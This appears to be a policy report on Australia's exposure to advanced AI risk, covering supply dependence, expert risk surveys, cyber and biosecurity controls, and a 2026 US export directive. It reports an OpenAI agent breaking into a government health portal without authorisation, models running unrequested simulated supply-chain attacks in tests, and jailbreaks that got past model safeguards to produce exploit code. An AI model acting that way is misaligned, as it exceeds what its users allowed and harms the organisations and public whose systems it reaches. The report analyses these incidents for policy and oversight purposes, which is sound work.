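# Australia's exposure to advanced AI risk: alliances, critical infrastructure and policy options

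## Australia's position and what an assessment of its exposure must answer

Australia uses advanced artificial intelligence (AI) heavily but builds none of the most capable systems. Its exposure to advanced AI risk is the harm it could suffer when those systems fail, when someone uses them against Australian targets, or when the foreign companies and governments that control them withdraw access. A few large operators run Australia's banking, electricity and news media, so one failure can affect much of the population. Australia also buys most of its AI from companies based in the United States, with which it shares intelligence.

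### The technology and who supplies it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the products that run on them. The Australian government describes it as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", a phrase quoted by the law firm Piper Alderman in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Under both definitions, a model that counts as frontier this December may no longer count a year later. The government has not yet announced the thresholds that would make its definition a legal test.

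A model is software whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers using large amounts of text, code and images until the model gives useful answers. The finished numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

Most frontier developers, the companies that train these models, keep the weights of their best ones on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can change a model overnight, refuse a customer or switch the service off. Other developers publish their weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Australia could fall back on an open-weight model if access to American services failed, but no regulator can take one away from a criminal.

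Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that AI needs. Training a frontier model uses an enormous amount of compute before the model can be sold. Inference, which means running the finished model, uses a little for each request. Australia buys frontier models rather than building them, so it can do without training compute, though it will have no frontier models of its own. If it lost access to inference compute, every Australian firm that relies on AI would stop getting answers the same day.

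An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal. An agent with a wrong plan can delete a file or enter a computer without permission, whereas a chatbot with a wrong answer misleads its reader. Programmers have adopted agents quickly. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub, the code-sharing site Microsoft owns, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

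The American companies OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) lead frontier AI development. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are the other large source of models, many of them open-weight. Nvidia, also American, designs most of the AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Most customers rent time on these chips from a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google. Google therefore both makes its own models and rents out the computing that other companies' models run on.

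### Australia in figures

Australia had 27.9 million people at the end of March 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *National, state and territory population* (2026). Its economy produces very roughly A$3 trillion of goods and services a year. It is growing slowly, by 0.3% in the September quarter and 1.9% over the year, according to the Bureau's *Australian National Accounts* (2026).

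Australia has none of the world's frontier models, and the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, expects that to continue. It considers home-grown frontier labs infeasible because of the size of Australia's economy and the current leaders' head start, but thinks the country could become a dependable place to host AI infrastructure.

Compute is harder to measure because machines can be counted by where they are or by who controls them. The number of machines in Australia is growing. Investment in data centres grew strongly in the September quarter, but imports moderated its contribution to economic growth, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian economy grew 0.3% in the September quarter* (2026). Inside Retail's *Australia’s economic growth has slowed, making another RBA rate hike less likely* explains that most of a data centre's value lies in its servers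 and chips, all of which Australia imports. OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Equipment in Sydney is within reach of Australian law and police. But an assessment that counts megawatts will miss that hosting the equipment does not give Australia the model weights, the replacement chips or the power to decide who gets served.

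Estimates of how many Australians use AI vary considerably by source. Microsoft estimates that 39.5% of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in the first quarter of 2026, which places Australia 11th in the world, behind New Zealand at 43.0% and the United Kingdom at 42.2% but well ahead of the United States at 31.3%. Microsoft infers these figures from usage data for its own products, adjusted for market share and internet access. The Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), based on work in partnership with Google, reports a survey of more than 3,500 adults in which 48.6% had used it at least once.

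The market analyst Telsyte, in *Four in five AI users now engage monthly* (2026), gives a much higher estimate of 17.4 million users, or 77% of everyone aged 16 and over, with 5.2 million using AI every day. Different definitions can't explain the whole gap, because Telsyte's monthly users alone make up about 63% of that age group, more than the share of adults in the university's survey who had *ever* tried generative AI. Telsyte may be counting AI features inside other products, or its sample may lean towards people who like technology. A safer estimate is that between two-fifths and half of adults use AI deliberately, and far fewer use it daily.

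Estimates of AI adoption vary even more for businesses. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* gives a figure of 12% for all firms, from a survey of nearly 7,000. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of small and medium firms had adopted AI to some degree between December 2025 and February 2026, based on a monthly survey by the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes adoption. *NAB report reveals AI adoption highest for SMEs in property and finance* (Tse, 2026) reports a figure of 42% from a survey of about 670 such firms by the bank NAB.

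The figures differ partly because they cover different periods. The Bureau surveyed firms between October 2025 and February 2026 but asked about the financial year that ended in June 2025, while the National AI Centre tracks current use. They also differ because the Centre counts firms with only limited, one-off use. The Centre polls as few as 400 owners and managers a month. The Bureau's 12% is more reliable, though it is probably too low by now.

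The average firm is a poor guide to exposure, though, because a count of firms gives a café the same weight as a national bank. The Bureau found AI in 35% of large businesses, against about 11% of small and micro ones. Information, media and telecommunications had the highest rate of any industry at 38%, while finance and insurance stood at 24%, up from 1% in 2021–22. Adoption is therefore highest among the firms whose failure would hurt the most people, and a few operators dominate two of the leading industries. AI use is more widespread still in government. IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reports a National Archives survey in which 87% of 175 federal agencies used AI in some form, though only 15% used it to manage their records.

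None of these percentages measures how much firms depend on AI. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft its newsletters and a firm that uses one to screen every payment both count as users, though the first would hardly notice a week without AI.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

People who study floods and earthquakes split risk into three parts, which also works for AI. The hazard is what an AI system or its user might do. Exposure, in this narrower sense, is what would be hit in Australia. Vulnerability is how badly those things would be hit and how fast they would recover.

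In October 2026, security researchers overseas used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and the Australian government took down several of its websites and urgently patched them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The hazard was that an attacker would use a similar model to find the same flaws first and break in. The exposure was every Australian system that ran on the language, whoever owned it. The vulnerability depended on how quickly staff could install the fix, what data an intruder could reach from the website, and how long the public could manage with the site offline. Few people would mind losing a page of statistics for two days, but a site that pays benefits has to be restored sooner.

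The agencies in this example need not have used AI themselves. Someone else's AI can find a vulnerability in software run by an organisation that has never bought an AI product, so adoption figures measure only part of the exposure.

The split also helps in judging a policy, because most measures act on only one part, and a minister who claims that a measure makes the country safer should be able to say which. Safety rules for developers are meant to reduce the hazard. Spreading services across different suppliers reduces exposure to any one of them. Backups, manual procedures and fast patching reduce vulnerability. The hazard mostly arises abroad, where the developers train their models and many of the likely attackers live, so Australia can affect it only through law, persuasion and its allies. It has much more control over its exposure and vulnerability.

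Concentration risk affects both exposure and vulnerability but deserves separate treatment. It is the risk that one failure does wide damage because many users depend on the same few firms or suppliers. Suppose four companies each lose their AI service on one day in a hundred. If they use four unrelated suppliers, all four lose service together on about one day in a hundred million. If they share a supplier, all four lose service together on one day in a hundred. Each company loses the same number of days either way, so its own risk manager may see nothing wrong, but when the supplier is shared, customers of a company that has failed can't switch to one of the other three.

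An assessor has to trace each service to the model, the data centre and the company that can switch it off, because counting brands will not reveal shared dependence. Four companies may buy from four AI vendors that all rent computers from one hyperscaler or resell one developer's model.

### The main public bodies

Responsibility in Canberra is spread over several organisations. These are the ones that matter most:

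- The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) collects foreign signals intelligence and is the government's technical agency for cyber security.
- The Department of Home Affairs leads national security policy on AI and sets protective security rules for federal agencies, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.
- The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, or industry department, handles AI policy for business and houses the Australian AI Safety Institute, which tests and studies advanced models.
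- The Office of AI, which dates from 15 July 2026, coordinates the drafting of the mandatory AI Standards across government, as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* explains.
- The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds, and gives them guidance on managing the risks of AI.
- The Australian Energy Market Operator runs the main wholesale electricity markets and keeps supply and demand in balance on the grids that serve them.

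The government also plans a regulator for frontier AI companies. Until it exists, and probably afterwards, a serious failure will involve several agencies. If a hyperscaler's outage stopped a bank's fraud checks and an electricity retailer's billing, APRA would have authority over the bank but not the retailer.

### What an assessor must answer

The questions below build on one another. Ranking the risks shows which tests are worth running, the tests show where Australia is weak, and those results are needed to judge whether a new law or data centre would help.

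1. Which AI risks matter most for Australia in particular, given both how likely they are and how much damage they would do there?
2. Would access to foreign models and compute hold if a supplier, or the government in Washington, had a reason to restrict it? If not, how long could Australian users manage?
3. What do the alliances add in warning, expertise and access, and what do they cost in freedom to choose? The main ones are Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership with Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and AUKUS, the defence technology partnership with the last two.
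4. Which suppliers do the banks and the payments system have in common, and could people still buy food if one of them failed?
5. Can an attacker with AI, or a faulty AI system, reach the controls of the electricity grid and other critical infrastructure, or only the office computers around them?
6. Could AI distort what voters learn before an election, and are there enough independent newsrooms left to correct it?
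7. Who would notice an AI incident, who would they tell, and how soon? In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics portal, and as The Straits Times reports, OpenAI did not alert the government until September.
8. How much testing of frontier models can a small Australian workforce do for itself, and which results must it take from others?
9. Can Australian law bind a developer whose staff, servers and weights are all abroad, and what would make that developer comply rather than leave?
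10. Should Australia bargain for secure access to American AI, build more at home, or pool its efforts with other middle powers, and how much of each can it afford?

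## Deciding which AI risks matter most for Australia

An assessor with a limited budget has to decide which AI risks to test first. Four dominate the national security argument: cyber attacks that use AI, biological or chemical weapons built with its help, loss of control (an AI system escaping human direction), and misuse by foreign states. Ranking state misuse separately counts the same damage twice, because a hostile government would mostly act through one of the other three, especially cyber attack.

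Analysts usually compare different kinds of risk by expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. To set policy priorities, they also have to consider how much an Australian measure could change either number. A large risk that the government can barely affect may deserve less money than a smaller one that it can halve.

### The survey of 64 experts

The *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test* (Greg Sadler and colleagues, August 2025) found that 78–93% of experts rate the government's measures against AI threats as inadequate. Australian campaigners for AI law often quote this finding. Good Ancestors, the Australian long-term risk charity that produced the test, repeated it in a later submission on powers over high-risk technology vendors.

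They surveyed 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law, according to Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025). The experts judged five threats on three points:

- whether current government measures were adequate;
- how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years;
- how severe that harm would be if it came.

Harm counted as moderate from about 9 deaths or A$20 million, significant from 41 deaths or A$200 million, severe from 201 deaths or A$2 billion, and catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. Experts who called a threat "likely or probable" gave it at least a 55% chance.

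| Threat | Measures inadequate | Moderate harm likely (55%+) | Significant harm or worse | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents (an agent bungles the task its user set) | 78% | 71% | 48% | not given |
| Unauthorised agents (an agent competently does something its user never asked for) | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse (someone strips the safeguards from a published model) | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
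| Access to dangerous capabilities (a model helps someone hack or build weapons) | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

The experts surveyed generally did not think the most likely threats were the most damaging. They ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top-priority threat. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article by the survey's researchers, puts the chance of that threat at 40–50% over five years and its harm in the severe band. It puts the chance of loss of control at 10–20%.

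The survey's "dangerous capabilities" category covers both hacking and bioweapons, so its results don't rank one against the other. A large company could absorb a cyber attack that costs A$20 million, whereas an engineered disease would be a national emergency. Cyber attacks probably account for most of the 40–50%, while biology accounts for most of the feared deaths.

Australia has no national risk assessment, so the researchers used Britain's as a benchmark. On that basis, The Strategist ranks all five AI threats above terrorist attacks on public transport and above fuel security concerns, and calls loss of control comparable to a pandemic. But this compares AI experts' opinions about Australia with a British government assessment of Britain. Australia's fuel risk could easily differ from Britain's, since Australia imports most of its fuel over long sea routes.

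The comparison with a pandemic is also loose, because the "catastrophic" band covers a wide range of death tolls. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gave a pandemic a 5–25% chance and associated it with more than 200,000 British deaths, as The Record reported. That would be roughly 80,000 deaths in a population of Australia's size, whereas loss of control would fall in the same band with just over 1,000 deaths.

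### How much weight the survey can bear

People who worry about a subject are more willing to answer a survey about it. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the press release for the survey, says the experts came from top universities, law firms and AI labs, but it doesn't explain how the researchers recruited them or how many declined. If another 64 experts declined, and only half of them thought the measures against unreliable agents inadequate, the share among everyone invited would be 64% rather than 78%.

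Before its survey, Good Ancestors had also coordinated a campaign for an Australian AI Act and a safety institute ahead of the federal election, as *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* describes. The survey report then found that an AI Act was the best way to make developers assess their models and install safeguards.

The adequacy question is the least useful of the three. An expert might call the measures against loss of control inadequate because the Australian government has made too little effort, or because no government knows what would be adequate. The 78–93% range also describes earlier measures. Since August 2025, the government has opened the Australian AI Safety Institute and announced mandatory AI Standards.

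Even a perfectly recruited panel would have little evidence about rare events. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and no AI system has since escaped control and killed a thousand people. At 95% confidence, four years without such an event rule out only a yearly chance above about 50%. A 15% chance over five years is about 3% a year, and a 1.5% chance is about 0.3% a year, so the record is consistent with both. It may also be a poor guide to future risk because the models keep changing.

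A larger international study has less of a problem with who answered, but it still lacks data. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks over several rounds and revise their ratings after seeing each other's reasons. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

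The panel agreed less about which risks matter most. When asked for their top three concerns, 26.8% of the experts named weapons and cyber attacks, the most common answer, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Power centralisation followed at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. The list of vulnerable sectors may be more useful for Australia. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable, and a few large operators dominate two of those sectors in Australia.

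The Delphi study and the Australian survey use different scales for "catastrophe". The Delphi study's examples include more than a million deaths or more than US$100 billion in damage worldwide (about US$12 per person). The Australian survey uses A$20 billion (about A$700 per Australian). A risk could therefore meet the Delphi study's financial threshold and do Australia little harm.

### An expected-harm calculation

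The Strategist's figures allow a rough calculation. For dangerous capabilities, the midpoint of the 40–50% probability range is 45%. The severe band runs from A$2 billion to A$20 billion a year, and the calculation uses the geometric mean, A$6.3 billion, because it is a better midpoint than the simple average for such a wide range. For loss of control, the middle probability is 15%. The catastrophic band has no upper limit, so the calculation uses its lower limit of A$20 billion.

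| Assumption | Dangerous capabilities | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Survey's figures | 45% × A$6.3bn = A$2.8bn | 15% × A$20bn = A$3.0bn or more |
| Loss of control ten times less likely | A$2.8bn | 1.5% × A$20bn = A$0.3bn or more |
| Dangerous capabilities ten times less likely | 4.5% × A$6.3bn = A$0.28bn | A$3.0bn or more |

Each amount is one year's damage multiplied by the chance that the event happens within five years. The two threats are almost equal on the survey's figures. Dividing either probability by ten would make that threat's amount about a tenth of the other's, and nobody has the evidence to rule out the lower probability for either threat.

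Severity matters just as much. If an escaped system would cost A$200 billion rather than A$20 billion, a 1.5% chance again gives an expected cost of A$3 billion. Counting deaths instead of dollars also changes the order, with about 200 expected deaths from dangerous capabilities and at least 150 from loss of control. The survey therefore doesn't show which of these two risks is worse.

It separates both of them more clearly from unreliable agents. Only 48% of the experts thought an unreliable agent would do A$200 million of damage or more, so the median answer is below that. Even if such damage were certain, its expected cost would be under A$200 million, which is less than that of either other threat after its tenfold cut. This result depends on middle values and could fail at the edges of the bands, but it is much more reliable than the ranking of the top two threats.

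### What the models could do by 2026

The experts in the Australian survey answered before some large advances in AI's cyber capabilities. The evidence in 2025 was already worrying. Good Ancestors cites a Google AI agent that found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. It also cites a North Korean state scheme that used Anthropic's Claude to get jobs by fraud.

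In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI restricts access to the model's full cyber abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs that version carried out a simulated supply-chain attack, which means breaking into a supplier to reach its customers, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

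The 29.2% figure is not a criminal's chance of success, because a criminal using the public product faces those filters and a real bank has defenders who may notice the attack. The institute measured both models, so the rise from one to the next is more informative.

Nobody had asked either model to attack those targets, so the test is also relevant to whether people can control AI agents, as is the OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian health statistics portal in June. The survey classifies such behaviour as unauthorised agent action, separately from loss of control. These cases make it more credible that an AI system would exceed its instructions, but they are little evidence of how often one would then resist every attempt to stop it.

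The evidence on biological risk differs between written tests and laboratory tests. Developers started warning about their models in 2025, when Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early warning threshold for helping a poorly resourced person towards a mass-casualty weapon, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 might give novices meaningful help. Australians for AI Safety note that the UK institute found several ways around GPT-5's refusals. In written tests, the models now beat most specialists. One outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, a result cited in EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026).

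The only randomised trial of novices found that access to AI made no significant difference to their laboratory work. Growing cells and handling samples take practice, which even correct advice doesn't replace. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and its result doesn't rule out an effect.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. If that is right, the near-term worry is a state programme or a well-funded group with trained staff, rather than a lone amateur using a chatbot.

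On this evidence, AI-enabled cyber attack by criminals or states is the most important AI risk for Australia. The capability exists, the targets are in Australia, and patching and backups would reduce the damage. Biological weapons come second. An attack with them is much less likely but could kill far more people, and some of the useful controls are cheap. Loss of control is the hardest risk to rank. It may be the largest, but its probability is mostly guesswork and the developers who could prevent it are overseas. For now, Australia's money is better spent on testing models and containing agents than on plans for an escaped superintelligence.

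### Biological controls within Australia's reach

Australia can't stop people from using a foreign AI model to learn how to make a pathogen, but it can make the materials harder to get. Companies sell synthetic DNA and RNA to order, and a customer with the right sequences and enough skill could use them to engineer a virus. Sellers can screen orders by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is.

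Large suppliers of synthetic DNA, such as Twist Bioscience, IDT and GenScript, already screen orders voluntarily. Australian import permits did not require screening in May 2026, when more than 120 experts, parliamentarians and members of the public wrote to the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, as EIN Presswire reports. The Biosecurity Act 2015 lets the Director of Biosecurity attach conditions to import permits, so the government could require screening without a new law. SYNAPSE, which the agriculture and home affairs departments co-chair, already brings together the police, Defence and the national science agency, CSIRO, to work on this problem.

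A permit condition would leave gaps. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can print DNA on its own premises and import only chemicals. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology* therefore lists these machines as a control point, along with DNA suppliers and biofoundries (automated laboratories that build organisms). A buyer could also split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking orders from several suppliers, and no single supplier would notice. An Australian permit also wouldn't stop a disease made abroad from arriving with a passenger. Australia needs disease surveillance and hospital capacity for that, and both would also help in a natural outbreak.

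Exports are also part of the problem, and Australia has unusual standing to address them. After Iraq used chemical weapons in 1984, Australia convened the countries whose inconsistent export controls had helped make the attacks possible. This forum, the Australia Group, still coordinates controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) notes that members have already discussed AI there and proposes giving that work priority. It also suggests that Australia consider controls on new chemical compounds. If an AI system can design a toxic molecule that is on no control list, listing individual chemicals becomes less effective, so regulators may have to control families of similar molecules instead.

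These measures look like good value even if AI adds little to the danger, because the same checks would catch a trained biologist who had never used a chatbot.

### Everyday harms or frontier risks first?

The government divides AI safety into near-term and longer-term risks. The near-term risks that assistant technology minister Andrew Charlton listed in his 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum* include chatbots that are unsafe for children, faulty medical devices, surveillance of workers and unfair automated decisions about welfare. The longer-term ones are frontier risks such as biological weapons, autonomous systems with little human oversight, and AI that pursues goals its makers never intended. He wants policy to consider both without letting either crowd out the other.

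Many people in Australian policy would put the everyday harms of AI first, and they have a good case because these harms have already happened. Under Robodebt, an automated scheme, the government pursued welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe, and a royal commission reported on its failures in 2023. The scheme did this damage without a frontier model, using software that was crude by today's standards. The Senate committee report *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* calls biased results a major and widely recognised risk of AI. The think tank Per Capita's *Submission to the Productivity Commission's Five pillars of productivity inquiry* (2025) complains that the productivity debate ignores harm to workers, breaches of privacy and copyright, and inequality.

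Because the expert survey's scale measures harm in deaths and dollars, it also gives little weight to everyday harms, such as spending a year fighting a false debt or being rejected for a job by a biased system.

Australia can also do more about everyday harms, because the offender is usually an Australian company or department that an Australian court can reach. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Australian Privacy Principles must disclose the kinds of decisions they automate and the kinds of personal information they use to make them. ADM+S, a research centre that studies automated decision-making, wants parliament to go further and impose a digital duty of care on online platforms.

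One reason to prioritise frontier risks is a gap in regulation. The Strategist points out that Australia had regulators for AI in medical devices and aviation in 2025, but none responsible for general-purpose models. Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, argues that the Productivity Commission's approach suits ordinary technology but fails for advanced AI, whose abilities are general and develop unpredictably. Waiting for proof is also riskier when the harm can't be reversed, such as the release of a virus, than when the government can refund victims later, as it did after the Robodebt court case.

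The public seems to want the stricter rules. Nine in ten Australians surveyed by the University of Queensland said that safeguards such as mandatory testing of frontier systems and independent audits would increase their trust in AI (Noetel, 2026). That is easy to agree with, though, since few people would say that a safety test made them trust something less.

The two programmes compete less than their supporters suggest. A permit condition on synthetic DNA, for example, takes no staff from the privacy regulator. The programmes do compete for parliamentary time, and the best way to set priorities is to ask whether Australia could repair the damage afterwards. Safeguards against irreparable harm have to be in place before the first case, even though nobody can say how likely that case is. For harms that can be repaired, existing regulators can start now and improve the rules as complaints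 come in.

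## Checking whether access to foreign models and computing would hold

When an Australian bank sends a question to a frontier model, the answer depends on chips, the data centre that houses them, the cloud service that rents them out, and the model that runs on them. A different company may control each layer, and if any layer fails, the bank gets no answer. The bank's risk managers will already have planned for accidents, but an assessor also has to ask who could stop the supply on purpose and how much notice the bank would get.

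### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Who controls it | How Australia could lose it | How it could get slower or dearer | When users would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and other US designers; TSMC in Taiwan | US export controls, or a war over Taiwan | Sellers fill bigger customers' orders first | Over months or years |
| Data centre | US hyperscalers, or Australian firms such as NEXTDC | A fault, or the owner closes it | The owner builds new capacity elsewhere | The same day for a fault |
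| Cloud service | Mostly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google | The provider closes accounts, by choice or under a US order | Fees rise once moving away is hard | Within hours |
| Model | Mostly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The developer withdraws it, by choice or under a US order | Australians get new models late or pay more | Within minutes |

If the United States stopped selling chips to Australia, the ones already installed in Sydney would keep working. Users would feel the loss gradually, as machines wore out and demand grew, so a chip ban would leave time to respond, unlike the loss of a model. The US government has restricted chip exports before, and Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, three researchers at the Queensland University of Technology, warn that allies such as Australia are not exempt.

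Delays and price rises can happen without a government order. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) describes today's conditions as a buyer's market that is unlikely to last. Developers could raise prices once customers have built their systems around a product. If computing power runs short, they could also release their most demanding models in larger markets first, and cloud companies could send chips to American customers.

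Australian-owned cloud companies such as AUCloud and Vault Cloud could replace an American provider for some customers, but they are far smaller than the hyperscalers and run on imported American chips. None of them hosted a frontier model when Merchant wrote in August 2026.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyber defenders could use it.

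Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their method led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly alerted the Trump administration, according to *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, an Economist article in The Nightly. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic did not mention a refusal in its account.

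The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June in Washington, which was 7:21 am on Saturday in Sydney. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

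The department used an "is-informed letter", a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds it gave:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
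- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when goods might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that either ground could support the order. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order also covered Australians and Canadians. Harvard Law Review called that choice of rule odd and noted that the department had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. US companies had long relied on three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but the department acted as if it already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the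 order set aside.

The order's weak legal basis should not reassure Australia much, because the order worked from the first evening, long before any court could rule on it. If a court had struck it down, Hyland-Wood and colleagues would have expected the US government to change the regulations.

Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. An online service can estimate a user's location, but that does not establish their citizenship. To comply precisely, Anthropic would have had to block an Australian working in Ohio and serve an American working in Brisbane.

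Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the government reviewed Amazon's evidence. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming work. It promised US agencies earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic's account of the settlement names American agencies and companies but no foreign government.

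The US government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July. Subscribers could use it within their plans for one week, then had to buy credits.

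### What the directive did to Australian users

Researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia lost Fable 5 without warning, according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues. The practical damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and few organisations build anything essential on a model that new. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout.

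Firms whose software switches automatically to the newest model were most at risk. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every tool that could call either model, including outside vendors' products that may route requests to them without telling the customer. An Australian firm can check for such dependence in advance by blocking its main model in a test environment for a day and recording which tools stop working.

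Whether Australia's cyber defenders lost access is less clear. Information Age reported that national security agencies had lost Mythos two weeks after getting it. But Anthropic had offered them Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If so, Australian agencies could keep using Mythos Preview. The Commerce Department's letter of 30 June refers more loosely to "the Mythos or Fable models", which leaves some doubt about what the order covered.

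The directive is therefore strong evidence that Washington can cut off Australian users within hours, but much weaker evidence of how they would cope, because they had barely started using the product they lost and had good substitutes for it.

### Waiting for the restricted cyber models

Australia had already waited for access to Mythos Preview, even though no export control was in place. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and judged it too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding security flaws. The company shared it through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations search their own software for flaws before attackers do.

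The first members were about 50 mostly American organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. The US and British governments also had access, while Australia had briefings. The Australian government was working with Anthropic on vulnerabilities that month, according to The Star's *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). Cyber Daily reports that Anthropic briefed the Treasury and the Reserve Bank before it offered anyone in Australia access.

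Anthropic offered Australian organisations access about two months after launching Project Glasswing. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. ASD told Information Age that it welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government and private companies. Anthropic named no Australian members. According to iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*, a spokesperson said that access was "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or run systems in core sectors. Capital Brief reported that the same expansion included France, India and Japan, so Australia's close alliance with the United States had not given it earlier access than those countries.

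Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models, possibly without safeguards, within 6 to 12 months of June. On that estimate, defenders had 8 to 14 months from April to find and fix flaws before attackers could easily get the same help. Australian organisations spent two of those months outside the programme, which is between a seventh and a quarter of the time. They still benefited when members fixed widely used products such as operating systems and web browsers, but nobody in the programme was checking software that only an Australian bank uses.

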